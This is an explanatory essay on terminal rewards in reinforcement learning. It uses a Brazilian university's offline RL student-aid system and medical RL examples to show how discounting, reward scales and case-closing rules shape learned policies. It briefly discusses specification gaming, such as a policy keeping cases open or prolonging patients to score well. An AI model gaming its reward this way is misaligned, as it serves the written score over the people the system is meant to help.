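# Sparse Terminal Rewards in Sequential Decision Support: What a Policy Rewarded Only for the Final Outcome Optimises

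## Sequential decision support and a student-aid system as the running example

Sequential decision support is software that recommends an action at each step of a case. A person may then accept, change or reject the recommendation. The case may be a patient in intensive care, whose doctors adjust a drug dose every few hours, or a student whose university decides each term what help to offer. Each action changes the situation in which the next one is chosen. For example, a student who gets help with rent this term may start the next with different grades and different needs. Many of these systems come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores, called rewards, how to choose actions over a series of steps. Someone has to decide what earns a reward and when. The simplest option is to score only the final result. This is called a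 terminal reward, and it can differ from zero only at the last step of the case.

In *Discovering an Aid Policy to Minimize Student Evasion Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, de Lima and Krohling (2021) used records from the Federal University of Espírito Santo (UFES), a public university in Brazil, to design a system that recommends aid for students term by term and earns a reward only when a student graduates. "Evasion" is their word for dropout. They cite an OECD figure that in 2017 an average of 33% of students failed to complete the programmes they had entered. Most earlier research tried to predict which students would leave. Even with accurate predictions, a university must still decide how to respond, so they wanted a method that would propose which help to give to which student, and when.

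### States, actions and episodes

One step in this system is one academic term. At each step the software needs a description of the student's situation, called the state in reinforcement learning. The records held 37 features for each semester, including social and demographic ones. From these, de Lima and Krohling built ten features, all academic. Three describe the degree programme: its total course hours, the number of terms the university suggests and the maximum it allows. The other seven describe the student: the number of completed courses, and the mean and standard deviation of grades, hours per course and attendance in the term.

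A clustering algorithm, which groups similar records, then reduced the ten numbers to a single label. De Lima and Krohling tried X-means, which sets the number of groups by a statistical criterion, and OPTICS, which finds dense regions of any shape. With either algorithm, the state is only the label of the group that contains the student's term. Two students with the same label therefore get the same recommendation, even if they differ in other ways, such as family income.

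In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, a state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. A cluster of academic records does not contain all of that information. De Lima and Krohling acknowledge that nobody can observe a student's underlying situation directly, but they treat the observed record as the full state for simplicity.

An action is what the university does for the student in that term. The system has ten actions, each combining one of five student-aid options with either a mandatory supervised study plan or no plan. De Lima and Krohling do not name the five aid options, but the university's rules give some idea of what they may have been. UFES's *Portaria no 1831 de 25 de agosto de 2017* (2017) provides for help with food, study materials, housing and transport, among other things, and one of its stated aims is to reduce dropout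 with social or economic causes.

The study plan is probably the one in UFES's *Resolução nº 68/2017* (2017), though de Lima and Krohling do not confirm this either. Under that resolution, students get a plan if they have failed the same course three times, abandoned a semester, or accumulated course hours too slowly. The cut-off for slow progress is set by a formula, which gives 300 hours a semester for a 3,000-hour degree with eight suggested terms and a maximum of twelve. The student and the course coordinator draw up the plan together. A student who does not follow it moves to a stricter plan for finishing the degree, and can be dismissed from the university for not following that one. If this is the plan in the data, the "aid" is an obligation as well as a benefit, and the students who received it were by definition already in difficulty.

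UFES's *Resolução nº 38/2016* (2016) already included such plans before 2017. UFES's *Edital nº 14/2022* (2022) later moved students from separate housing, transport and materials payments to a single allowance, so a policy that chooses among the old options may no longer match what the university can offer.

An episode is one case from start to end, here one student's terms in a degree programme. The data cover 1,342 students who both began and ended their studies between 2008 and 2018, and 13,150 observed semesters, or just under ten per student. Every student had finished or left, so each episode has a known ending. However, selecting students this way skews the later entrants towards those who left early. For example, a student who began a four-year degree in 2016 would ordinarily be in the data only if they left before finishing.

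A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The records already reflect one policy: whatever mixture of regulation, budget and habit led university staff to give the aid they gave. Researchers call this the behaviour policy, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The purpose of learning is to produce a policy that does better than this one.

### Reward, return and action value

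"Better" needs a definition, and the reward supplies it. For a student in state $s_t$ who receives action $a_t$ in term $t$, de Lima and Krohling's definition of the reward, $r_t$, amounts to

$$r_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{when the episode ends at } s_t \text{ with academic success}\\ 0 & \text{in every other case.}\end{cases}$$

The reward includes nothing else. Their general description of the method allows negative rewards for undesired states, but the function they used has none. A student who leaves in the third term receives a zero for that term, and so does a student halfway through an excellent degree, though the second student may still receive a 1 later.

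Success also needs to be defined carefully. De Lima and Krohling define dropout from the degree programme's point of view, so not graduating from the programme counts as dropout whatever the reason, including transfer, withdrawal or poor performance. A student who leaves physics for nursing and qualifies as a nurse is therefore recorded as a dropout from physics, with an outcome of zero.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually reduced for the delay. The size of the reduction depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written γ. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. Counted from term $t$ in an episode that ends in term $T$, the return is

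$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k .$$

With a terminal reward, only the final reward in this sum can be nonzero, so the sum equals $\gamma^{\,T-t}$ if the student graduates and 0 if not. De Lima and Krohling set $\gamma$ at 0.99, so a student who graduates in the tenth term has a return of $0.99^9$, or about 0.91, counted from the first term. Students who graduate sooner therefore have a slightly higher return than those who graduate later.

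Nobody can know the return of an action in advance, because students in the same state who get the same help still fare differently, so the learner works with an average. The action value, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy π afterwards. In the student-aid system, it is close to the probability that the student graduates, reduced a little for the wait. Suppose that a study plan with a housing grant gave students in some cluster a 60% chance of graduating, always exactly five terms later. The action value would be 0.6 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.57. The difficulty is in estimating these values. Once a program has good estimates for all ten actions in a state, it only has to recommend the action with the highest one.

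### Learning from records alone

The usual way to estimate action values is by trial and error. In online reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again, often many thousands of times. This suits a video game, but with students it would mean giving or withholding housing grants partly to find out who drops out. Since the only reward arrives at the end of a degree, a single round of feedback would also take about five years.

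Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning a policy from a fixed set of past records, without trying out new actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists healthcare and education among the fields where collecting new data by trial is too expensive, and adds that in healthcare it is also dangerous. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds cases where exploration would be slow or "ethically impossible". De Lima and Krohling give cost, safety and ethics as their reasons. Training the program on simulated students, as engineers train robots in simulation, would be difficult. *The Impact of Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning on Student Performance* (Sanz Ausin, Maniktala and colleagues), which concerns tutoring software, notes that such human settings are hard to simulate and that the data are limited and noisy.

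The data is a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action that staff took, the reward and the next state. For example, the state might be one cluster, the action a study plan with no aid, the reward zero and the next state another cluster. "Offline" is a stricter term than "off-policy". An off-policy method can learn from data that another policy produced, but it often collects new data too. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis on learning from limited data, uses "offline" only for learning from the fixed dataset alone, and the student-aid system is offline in that sense.

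A program can imitate experienced staff through behaviour cloning, in which it learns to predict the recorded action from the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general survey of the field, explains that cloning assumes experts produced the data, whereas offline reinforcement learning can also make use of mediocre decisions. It does so by combining parts of different records. One student may have received well-chosen help in the first year and poor help later, and another the reverse. If their records pass through the same state, the learner can combine the first student's early help with the second student's later help, producing a sequence that no student in the data received.

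If nobody took an action in a given state, the records contain no evidence of what would have followed, and an offline learner cannot try the action to find out. De Lima and Krohling therefore describe the goal as the best policy obtainable from the given data, which may not be the optimal policy.

### How the program turns records into a policy

Their learner belongs to a family of methods called Q-learning, which rests on a relation between the value of an action now and the values available one step later. For the best possible policy, Levine and colleagues write it as

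$$Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\max_{a_{t+1}}Q^{*}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

The formula sets an action's value to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With a terminal reward, the immediate reward is zero in every term except a graduate's last. The program can therefore learn about a second-year decision only through its own estimate for the following term, which depends on its estimate for the term after that. Information about graduation travels back through these estimates one term at a time. The maximum in the formula selects the action with the highest current estimate in the next state, which may not be the one staff chose. This is how the learned policy comes to depart from the records.

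De Lima and Krohling used a version called a Dueling Double Deep Q-Network (Dueling Double DQN). A deep Q-network is a neural network that takes a state and outputs an estimated value for each action. Training draws random batches of transitions from the records and adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the right-hand side of the formula. "Double" refers to a second, slowly updated copy of the network. One copy selects the best next action and the other estimates its value, because a single network used for both steps tends to select actions whose values it overestimates. "Dueling" means that the network splits into two branches. One estimates the state's value regardless of what the university does, and the other estimates how much each action adds or subtracts.

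The neural network is tiny by current standards, with one layer of 128 units followed by two parallel layers of 32. Training one policy took 25 passes through the data in batches of 512, which ran in about 38 seconds on a laptop processor. The main constraint was evidently the number of final outcomes in the data, 1,342, rather than computing power.

### Recommendations that a person can overrule

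The system counts as decision support because the finished policy only makes recommendations, which a decision-maker at the university can review or change before anything happens. De Lima and Krohling also hope to relieve staff of some of the workload and pressure of deciding who needs help. Human review conflicts slightly with that aim, because a recommendation saves less work the more staff re-examine it.

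Human review also affects what the action values mean. Each value is a forecast of what happens if one given policy is followed in all later terms. When staff accept some recommendations and overrule others, the resulting policy is partly theirs and partly the program's, and the learned values are not forecasts for that mixed policy.

### Intended outcome, written reward and learned policy

Saying that this system "tries to keep students from dropping out" conflates three things that can differ. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, names them separately. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer writes into the system, perhaps a formula with penalties for slowness and for coming too near other objects. The revealed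 specification is what the system does in use.

In the student-aid system, the ideal specification corresponds to the outcome de Lima and Krohling want, a lower dropout rate and suitable help for each student. Their underlying aim is to avoid wasted public money, frustrated expectations and lost personal and professional potential. The design specification is the written reward, the 1 or 0 in the formula above. The closest match to a revealed specification is the learned policy, the table of recommendations produced by training. The match is loose because Rudner and Toner mean behaviour in real use, and de Lima and Krohling report no deployment. People can still inspect a learned policy before anyone acts on it.

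The intended outcome and the written reward can differ, as they do for the physics student who becomes a nurse. Nothing in de Lima and Krohling's stated concerns implies that this student's potential was wasted, yet the formula assigns zero, the same as for someone who gave up on education altogether. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, an AI laboratory, give an example of how such a difference can be exploited. A student rewarded for good homework marks copies a classmate's answers, which satisfies the literal instruction but teaches the student nothing.

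A learned policy can also fail when the written reward is exactly right. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning systems struggle to learn to reach even simple goals that take time or a sequence of decisions, and graduation takes both. The student-aid learner has to compare ten actions in every cluster using one informative number per student, and it cannot test its guesses.

The two kinds of failure need different fixes. Even if UFES changed the reward so that a successful transfer earned a 1, the system might still recommend the wrong aid, because hardly anyone in a given cluster had ever received the right one. With ten times as many student records but the present reward formula, the resulting policy would still treat the future nurse as a dropout.

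## What a terminal reward says, and what maximising it prefers

A learner with unlimited records and no estimation error would find the policy that scores highest on the student-aid formula, so it helps to know how the formula ranks policies before considering the difficulties of learning from 1,342 students. The ranking can change with the discount factor, the values assigned to success and failure, and the event that closes a case, even if the goal is still graduation.

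### Terminal, sparse, delayed and binary rewards

Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, where $T$ may differ from case to case. The reward is terminal if

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{when } t<T\\ R(\text{outcome}) & \text{when } t=T,\end{cases}$$

where $R$ assigns a number to each way the case can end. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, spell out the convention behind this definition. A case that reaches a terminal state stays there, and every later reward is zero. Any non-zero reward belongs to the step that leads into the terminal state. A graduate therefore does not go on earning for each year of holding a degree.

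The words "sparse", "delayed" and "binary" often appear alongside "terminal". A sparse reward is zero at nearly every step, but the nonzero rewards can come at any point. A delayed reward arrives some steps after the action that earned it. A binary reward has only two possible values. Each of the first four rewards in this table has just one of the four properties, and the student-aid reward has them all.

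| Reward | Terminal | Sparse | Delayed | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test mark, for a system that makes one decision: how long a revision session to offer just before the test | yes | no | no | no |
| The value of any prize a student wins, counted in the term of the win | no | yes | no | no |
| Each term's grade average, counted one term late | no | no | yes | no |
| 1 for each term in which the student passes every course, otherwise 0 | no | no | no | yes |
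| 1 at graduation, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A terminal reward is always sparse in a long episode and always delayed for the early actions, which is probably why people use "terminal", "sparse" and "delayed" interchangeably. A terminal reward does not have to be binary; a system could, for example, score each graduate by final grade average. Sparseness and delay mostly affect how hard a policy is to learn. Whether a policy counts as good depends on the values in $R$ and the discount factor.

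### Without discounting, the value is the probability of success

Take a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and set the discount factor γ to 1, so that delay costs nothing. Every episode then has a return of either 1 or 0, and the expected return of a policy π is

$$V(\pi)=1\times P_\pi(\text{success})+0\times P_\pi(\text{failure})=P_\pi(\text{success}).$$

A policy under which 80 students in 100 graduate has a value of 0.8. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox makes the same point about a board game with a reward of 1 for winning, and advises designers to look for rewards whose return is this easy to interpret.

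This interpretation also applies to single decisions. Fatemi and colleagues set γ to 1 and learned two sets of action values for patients in intensive care, one with a reward of +1 for recovery and one with −1 for death. In the second set, reversing the sign of an action's optimal value gives the lowest probability of death that any later course of treatment could achieve.

When γ = 1, the timing of the outcome doesn't affect a plan's value, so a plan under which a student graduates in term 12 is worth as much as one that leads to the same degree in term 8. Once the outcome is settled, all actions also have the same value. Fatemi and colleagues call a state a dead-end if the patient will die whatever the doctors do. On their scale, every treatment in a dead-end has a value of −1, so maximising value gives no reason to choose a gentle treatment over a harsh one. Similarly, when a student can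 no longer finish within the permitted number of terms, all ten aid actions, including help with rent, have a value of 0.

### How discounting trades graduates for speed

With γ below 1, success at step $T$ is worth only $\gamma^{T-1}$, and the value of a policy becomes

$$V(\pi)=P_\pi(\text{success})\times \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\gamma^{T-1}\mid \text{success}\right],$$

so a policy can score higher either because more students graduate or because the same number graduate sooner. The two can conflict. Suppose that a university must choose between a fast plan, which gives a student a 77% chance of graduating in term 8, and a slow plan with a lighter course load, which gives an 80% chance of graduating in term 12.

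| γ | Value of the fast plan | Value of the slow plan | Chance of graduating in term 8 that would equal the slow plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.718 | 0.716 | 76.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.251 | 52.5% |

The slow plan scores higher at γ = 1. At 0.99, the value de Lima and Krohling used, the fast plan scores slightly higher, although it produces 30 fewer graduates per thousand students. At 0.9, the fast plan would score higher even if its chance of success were only 53%, which would mean 270 fewer graduates per thousand than the slow plan. The last column is the slow plan's 80% chance of success multiplied by $\gamma^4$, because it finishes four terms later.

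Some such trade may be reasonable, since an earlier degree is worth something to the student and frees a place for someone else. But γ determines how many graduates the policy will give up to save a term, and projects tend to treat it as a technical setting. De Lima and Krohling, for example, list theirs with the learning rate and the batch size. The trade also depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 takes 4% off a reward four terms away, but if the same system made weekly decisions, it would take about two-thirds off a reward two years away.

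The discounted value is more intuitive when read as a probability. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows that, when the aim is to reach a target before some disaster, maximising a discounted reward for reaching it is equivalent to maximising the probability of reaching it before a random deadline that no action can influence. For the student-aid system, γ = 0.99 is equivalent to adding a 1% chance each term that a student leaves for reasons unrelated to grades or aid, and γ = 0.9 to adding a 10% chance. The fast plan's discounted value of 0.718 is exactly the probability of graduating with the added 1% risk. This risk is artificial, because the records already include all the students who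 really left.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the traditional practice is γ = 1 for tasks with an end and a lower γ for tasks without one, and that nobody has established fixed discounting as a model of human preferences. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that nearly all the self-driving research they examined used discounting anyway, because it helps deep reinforcement learning work. They treat it as part of the learning method and leave it out when they judge what a reward function encourages. A university could do the same by training with γ = 0.99 and then comparing the finished policies on the undiscounted probability of graduation. De Lima and Krohling's evaluation formulas also contain γ, so a policy that made graduation quicker but no more likely could score as an improvement.

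A designer who cares about speed has other options. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), on Markov decision processes in which some states make the goal unreachable, considers a two-stage rule. It ranks policies first by their probability of reaching the goal, then ranks those with the same probability by cost. Under this rule the slow plan beats the fast one, and speed would matter only between plans with the same success rate. The rule is rigid, though, since an 80.1% chance in term 12 would beat an 80% chance in term 8.

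The same paper also finds that a more flexible scheme, with a cost for each step and a fixed penalty $D$ for reaching a dead-end, can rank a state with some chance of success below a hopeless one. If a state's only available action costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and reaches the goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise a dead-end, the expected total cost is $\varepsilon(D+1)+(1-\varepsilon)D$, or $D+\varepsilon$. This is more than the penalty $D$ for a dead-end.

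### Rewarding success or penalising failure

A designer could just as well give −1 for a dropout. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022), a workshop paper on critically ill patients, reports that earlier medical systems with only terminal rewards used either +1 for release and −1 for death, or a negative reward for death alone. Together with the student-aid reward, these make three common scales, written as success/failure: 1/0, 1/−1 and 0/−1.

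At γ = 1, all three rewards rank policies the same way. If $p$ is the probability of success, their expected returns are $p$, $2p-1$ and $p-1$, which all rise with $p$. More generally, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reward and discount factor together determine how policies rank, and that the ranking stays the same if every expected return is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount.

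The second half of that rule does not hold under discounting. Subtracting 1 from the final reward lowers the return by $\gamma^{T-1}$, which varies with the length of the episode. A penalty for failure therefore shrinks the later the failure occurs.

The table shows the effect for two plans under which every graduate finishes in term 8. Under the early-exit plan, 80% of students graduate and the rest leave in term 2. Under the late-exit plan, 78% graduate and the rest leave in term 12. Each cell gives the early-exit plan's value first, then the late-exit plan's.

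| Success/failure | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/0 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.746, 0.727 | 0.383, 0.373 |
| 1/−1 | 0.60, 0.56 | 0.548, 0.530 | 0.203, 0.304 |
| 0/−1 | −0.20, −0.22 | −0.198, −0.197 | −0.180, −0.069 |

More students graduate under the early-exit plan, and at γ = 1 it scores higher on every scale. At γ = 0.99 it scores lower on the 0/−1 scale, because a dropout is worth −0.99 in term 2 but −0.895 in term 12. At γ = 0.9 it also scores lower on the 1/−1 scale. It scores higher at all three values of γ only on the 1/0 scale, because failure there is worth 0 whenever it happens.

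*SafeExplorer* (2026) studies learning systems that hand control to a recovery procedure when they get into danger, and it uses this type of penalty. A successful recovery scores 0, and one that fails after $k$ steps receives the penalty multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$. With a penalty of −100 and γ = 0.99, a failure after two steps would score −99 and a failure after fifty steps about −61.

Whether a later failure is better depends on the case. Extra weeks of life may be valuable to a patient, although not in every condition. For a student, leaving in term 12 instead of term 2 can mean five more years of study without getting a degree. A designer who picks 0/−1 because it looks equivalent to 1/0 has unknowingly treated later failure as better.

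A related mistake is to add a constant at every step instead of only at the end. Knox warns that this is harmless only if all possible episodes from a given state have the same length, which is rarely true where cases end in success or failure. Suppose the university kept the reward of 1 for graduation, set γ to 1, and subtracted 0.1 for each term to encourage speed. A student who graduates in term 8 would score 0.2. One who graduates in term 12 would score −0.2, which is lower than the −0.1 for a student who leaves after one term.

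### Late deaths and survival in medical systems

Medical researchers have to decide how much the timing of death should count. Cockrell, Larie and An (2022), in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, trained a program on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every six hours the program could raise or lower six immune signalling molecules. A patient who healed earned $1000\times0.999^{\text{step}}$, which in effect builds a discount into the reward. They say they included the step count to reward faster healing, penalise faster death and "not penalize prolongation of life (albeit in a diseased state)".

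The article's formula for death, $0.999^{\text{step}}-1000$, does not match the aim of making later deaths milder. It gives about −999.1 at step 100 and −999.6 at step 1,000, so a later death scores very slightly worse. The formula $-1000\times0.999^{\text{step}}$ would have achieved the aim. Elsewhere, the article describes the terminal rewards as a flat 1,000 and −1,000, in which case this term does not depend on timing. The three versions score a prolonged illness differently, and the article does not make clear which one the program learned from.

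In *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a program chooses temperature and blood-pressure targets every two hours. It receives a reward of 50 if the patient is alive at 28 days and −50 if the patient has died, along with a small intermediate reward. Zhang and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.99 and explain that late deaths therefore count nearly as much as early ones. But the records cover at most the first 72 hours, or 36 steps, and the final reward comes at the end of the record. If two patients with full records die on day 5 and day 27, the program receives the same −50 at the same step for both, so the discount does not distinguish between them. It does reduce the weight of any outcome at the end of a long record. At the first step of a 72-hour record, the final 50 is worth about 35.

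Discounting and intermediate rewards also make the results harder to interpret. Without them, an expected return of $V$ would correspond to a survival probability of $(V/50+1)/2$. By that formula, the program's estimated return of 28.978 would mean 79% survival. Zhang and colleagues report 88%, which they obtained in a separate step by relating expected returns to the proportion of patients who survived.

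Nanayakkara proposes to replace the usual discounted objective for critically ill patients with the probability of surviving the stay in intensive care. The method keeps the structure of Q-learning but changes the discount:

$$Q_S(s,a)=\bigl(1-h(s,a)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\max_{a'}Q_S(s',a')\right].$$

Here $h(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives treatment $a$ dies within the next hour. The value is 1 at release and 0 at death. The formula replaces the invented risk in a fixed γ with an estimate of each patient's real risk, so the discount is almost zero for a stable patient and severe for one close to death. The value can be read as a probability only if the average covers only patients who survive the hour. If it also includes those who died, with a value of 0, the formula counts each death twice.

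Nanayakkara tried the method on the records of 18,472 sepsis patients, 1,828 of whom died. With an ordinary discount and rewards of 1 and −1, patients who died still had a median value above 0.75, on a scale from the lowest value to the highest, in their last 24 hours. The survival version separated patients who died from survivors much more clearly. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the estimate of $h$ came from a model trained to predict death. Nanayakkara does not claim that the resulting treatment policies are better than those of doctors or earlier systems.

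### Choosing the terminal event

A terminal reward needs a rule for when a case is over and a rule for which endings count as success. Different rules can give the same records different rewards. In Zhang and colleagues' training data, 284 of 2,198 patients died in hospital and 362 died within 28 days. If success had meant leaving hospital alive, at least 78 patients would have moved from −50 to +50 with no change in their treatment. Nanayakkara counted release from intensive care as success and left out patients who died in hospital after that release. If those patients had been kept, they would have counted as survivors under the same definition. Counting transfer as dropout, as the student-aid system does, is a similar choice.

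Which plan a terminal reward favours depends on the closing date as well as the label. De Lima and Krohling let each case run until the student graduated or left. If a university instead closed every case at the end of term 8 and counted only graduates, the fast plan would be worth 0.77 at γ = 1 and the slow plan 0. If it closed cases at the end of term 12, the slow plan would be worth more. A deadline therefore works like a discount weight that is 1 until the closing date and 0 after it.

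Designers often leave the reward function, discount factor, ending conditions or step length out of their publications. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers on self-driving cars, and only one fully described all four. They had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

The problem is more serious when the policy can influence when a case ends. In Cockrell and colleagues' simulation, 61% of untreated patients recovered and 39% died, all within 21 simulated days. Under the trained policy, some patients instead had neither healed nor died by the time limit. Cockrell and colleagues explain that the treatment acted as life support for patients who would probably have died otherwise. They counted these patients as recovered only if their remaining damage was below a level from which simulated patients always healed. By this criterion, 90 of 100 patients recovered.

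The same patients scored better under the training reward, where a case that reached the cut-off earned neither the 1,000 points for healing nor the −1,000 for death. Leaving aside the rewards at each step, keeping an incurable patient alive until the cut-off was worth 1,000 points more than letting the patient die sooner. It is uncertain whether that incentive produced the life support, since the program may instead have been healing some patients slowly.

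An unresolved case earns 0 unless the designer provides otherwise, and what that 0 means depends on the scale. It equals failure on the 1/0 scale and lies halfway between failure and success on the 1/−1 scale. On the 0/−1 scale it equals success, so a policy could reach the highest possible score by keeping every case open. A university system scored on 0/−1 with a fixed cut-off date would score well by recommending whatever kept struggling students enrolled until then, whether or not they ever graduated. People can also exploit the way open cases are scored, as staff at training agencies did when they could choose when a trainee's case closed.

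### The indifference-point test

Since all these choices end up as numbers, it should be possible to check them against what people want. Knox and colleagues propose several ways to do this. The first is to compare two episodes that everyone would rank the same way and check whether their returns give the same ranking. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Seven of the nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher return, mainly because the car collected rewards for progress before crashing.

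The indifference-point test goes further and measures how much risk a reward function accepts. It needs three episodes, a bad one $A$, a middling one $B$ and a good one $C$, where $B$ is something one could have for certain. The test asks what chance of $C$, with $A$ as the alternative, would be exactly as good as a guaranteed $B$. If $G$ is the return, that probability $p$ satisfies

$$G(B)=p\,G(C)+(1-p)\,G(A),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}.$$

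Knox gives an example in which a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The ordering looks sensible, but driving has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever the probability of success exceeds $p$ = 50/60, or 83%. A car that crashed on one trip in ten would have an expected return of 4, so it would rank above leaving the car at home.

Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into kilometres per collision and compared it with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would manage. The strictest one allowed crashes about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, so comparing it with human drivers is unfair. The human figures are also only rough bounds on the risk that society accepts.

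A possible defence of mild crash penalties is that harsh ones teach an inexperienced policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can deal with this during training, by starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually, as long as the final reward function reflects the risk people would accept.

When the test is applied to graduation, $A$ is dropout, $B$ is certain graduation in term 12 and $C$ is graduation in term 8. On the 1/0 scale the indifference point is $\gamma^{4}$. At γ = 0.99 that is 96.1%, so maximising the student-aid reward means accepting up to a 3.9% risk of dropout to finish four terms sooner. The acceptable risk rises to 34% at γ = 0.9 and falls to zero at γ = 1. Few university officials could say what γ should be, but they could say whether they would let 39 students in a thousand drop out so that the rest could finish two years earlier.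 The highest dropout rate they would accept determines γ. If it were 10 in a thousand, $\gamma^4$ would be 0.99 and γ about 0.9975.

Officials, teachers and students may well give different answers, and education has no equivalent of the legal limit on drunk driving to set a rough bound. Muslimani and colleagues offer a broader check for such cases. They ask a person to rank possible results, then score how closely the reward function's ranking agrees, from −1 to 1. In their trial with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners in a small artificial test environment, the score made people 41% more successful at picking reward functions that produced good policies.

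The middle episode can also be one in which the physics student transfers and qualifies as a nurse. The student-aid reward gives this result 0, so the indifference point is also 0, and any chance of a physics degree would outrank a certain nursing qualification. If the university would give up the nursing qualification only for at least a 70% chance of the physics degree, the matching reward at γ = 1 would be 0.7.

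## What a final outcome leaves out

Giving a good transfer a reward of 0.7 would correct one omission in the student-aid reward, but many others would remain because each case would still be scored by a single number at the end. Apart from the small discount for delay, two cases with the same final number count as equally good, however different the students' years at university were.

### Students who earn the same reward

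The table compares pairs of students with equal rewards. The last column gives one way that raising the graduation rate could worsen what the reward leaves out.

| Omitted matter | Two students with the same reward | How more graduations could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | One graduate mastered the subject, another scraped through every exam | Study plans steer students towards the easiest courses |
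| Cost of aid | One graduate needed a bus pass, another five years of housing | Everyone gets the most expensive package |
| The student's time and debt | One dropout left after a term, another after six years with a loan to repay | Struggling students stay enrolled for a small chance of a degree |
| Partial results | One dropout took most of a degree's credits to another university, another left with none | The university discourages good transfers |
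| Who succeeds | One graduate would probably have finished without help, another had almost no chance without it | Aid goes to the students who are easiest to get through |
| Life after the degree | One graduate found work in the field, another never did | Study plans favour courses that are easy to pass over courses that are useful later |

The state that de Lima and Krohling built includes some of this information: grades and completed courses. But a good grade only helps the program predict who will graduate. It adds nothing to the value of the result, so an excellent term counts only as far as it makes a degree more likely. None of the state's ten features covers what aid costs.

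De Lima and Krohling want universities to avoid wasting public money and to turn more enrolments into skilled workers, which they consider essential for developing economies, especially in Latin America. Yet the reward has no term for money, and the policy earns the full reward for a graduate who never works in the field. Part of this is unavoidable, because careers can be observed only years after graduation, and a reward based on them would arrive too late to be of much use for learning.

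### A chess win and a degree

Programs that learn board games from a reward of 1 for a win do not have this problem. In chess, the rules define checkmate as the aim of the game, and the pieces have no value apart from their use in achieving it. A player who sacrifices a queen to force mate therefore loses nothing that matters.

A degree is partly a goal in itself, since some professions require one and many families are proud of one. It is also evidence that its holder has learned something. If a university lowered its pass mark, more students would graduate, but each degree would be weaker evidence of learning. A grade in a single course can also be an imperfect measure of learning. In *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) remark that students may want knowledge but mostly pursue a good grade, which they call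 a proxy goal.

What a student gives up along the way also matters in itself, whereas a lost bishop matters only for its effect on the game's result. Two more years of study might raise the chance of a degree by five percentage points, but they also take up two years of the student's life. A patient's survival is closer to a chess win than a degree is, because nobody wants it merely as evidence of something else, but days on a ventilator still matter to a patient who survives.

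### When an omitted matter suffers

Something left out of the reward is not necessarily harmed. At γ = 1, the action value is the probability of graduation, so anything the reward omits can influence a recommendation only through that probability. If help with rent lets a student quit a night job, the student's learning, sleep and chance of a degree may all improve. A policy that maximises the probability of graduation would then promote all three, even though only graduation is rewarded.

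A reward based only on the final outcome favours sacrificing a good it leaves out when doing so raises the chance of success. If more students finish with a study plan made up of the easiest courses than with a demanding plan, the reward favours the easy plan at the expense of learning. The same reward favours learning if more students finish with the demanding plan because it prepares them for later exams.

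A reward that ignores cost can also waste money. Suppose two kinds of aid are equally effective, but one costs three times as much. Nothing in the reward favours the cheaper one. The program's estimates for the two will almost never be exactly equal, so its choice will depend on estimation error. If the errors are of similar size, it will recommend the expensive kind about half the time.

### Aid that achieves almost nothing

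With no cost term, the program recommends aid that raises a student's chance of graduating by any amount. Suppose a package of aid costs 5,000 reais and raises a strong student's chance from 90.0% to 90.1%. The action values are 0.901 with the package and 0.900 without it, so the program recommends the package. For a thousand such students, the university would spend 5 million reais to gain one graduate.

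Jiang and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which tutoring software can intervene between a course's lectures but takes up students' time. The strongest students passed the basic course 97.9% of the time with no help and 100% of the time when the software tutored them at every opportunity. If the reward covered only passing, constant tutoring would rank first for these students, for a gain of about two passes per hundred.

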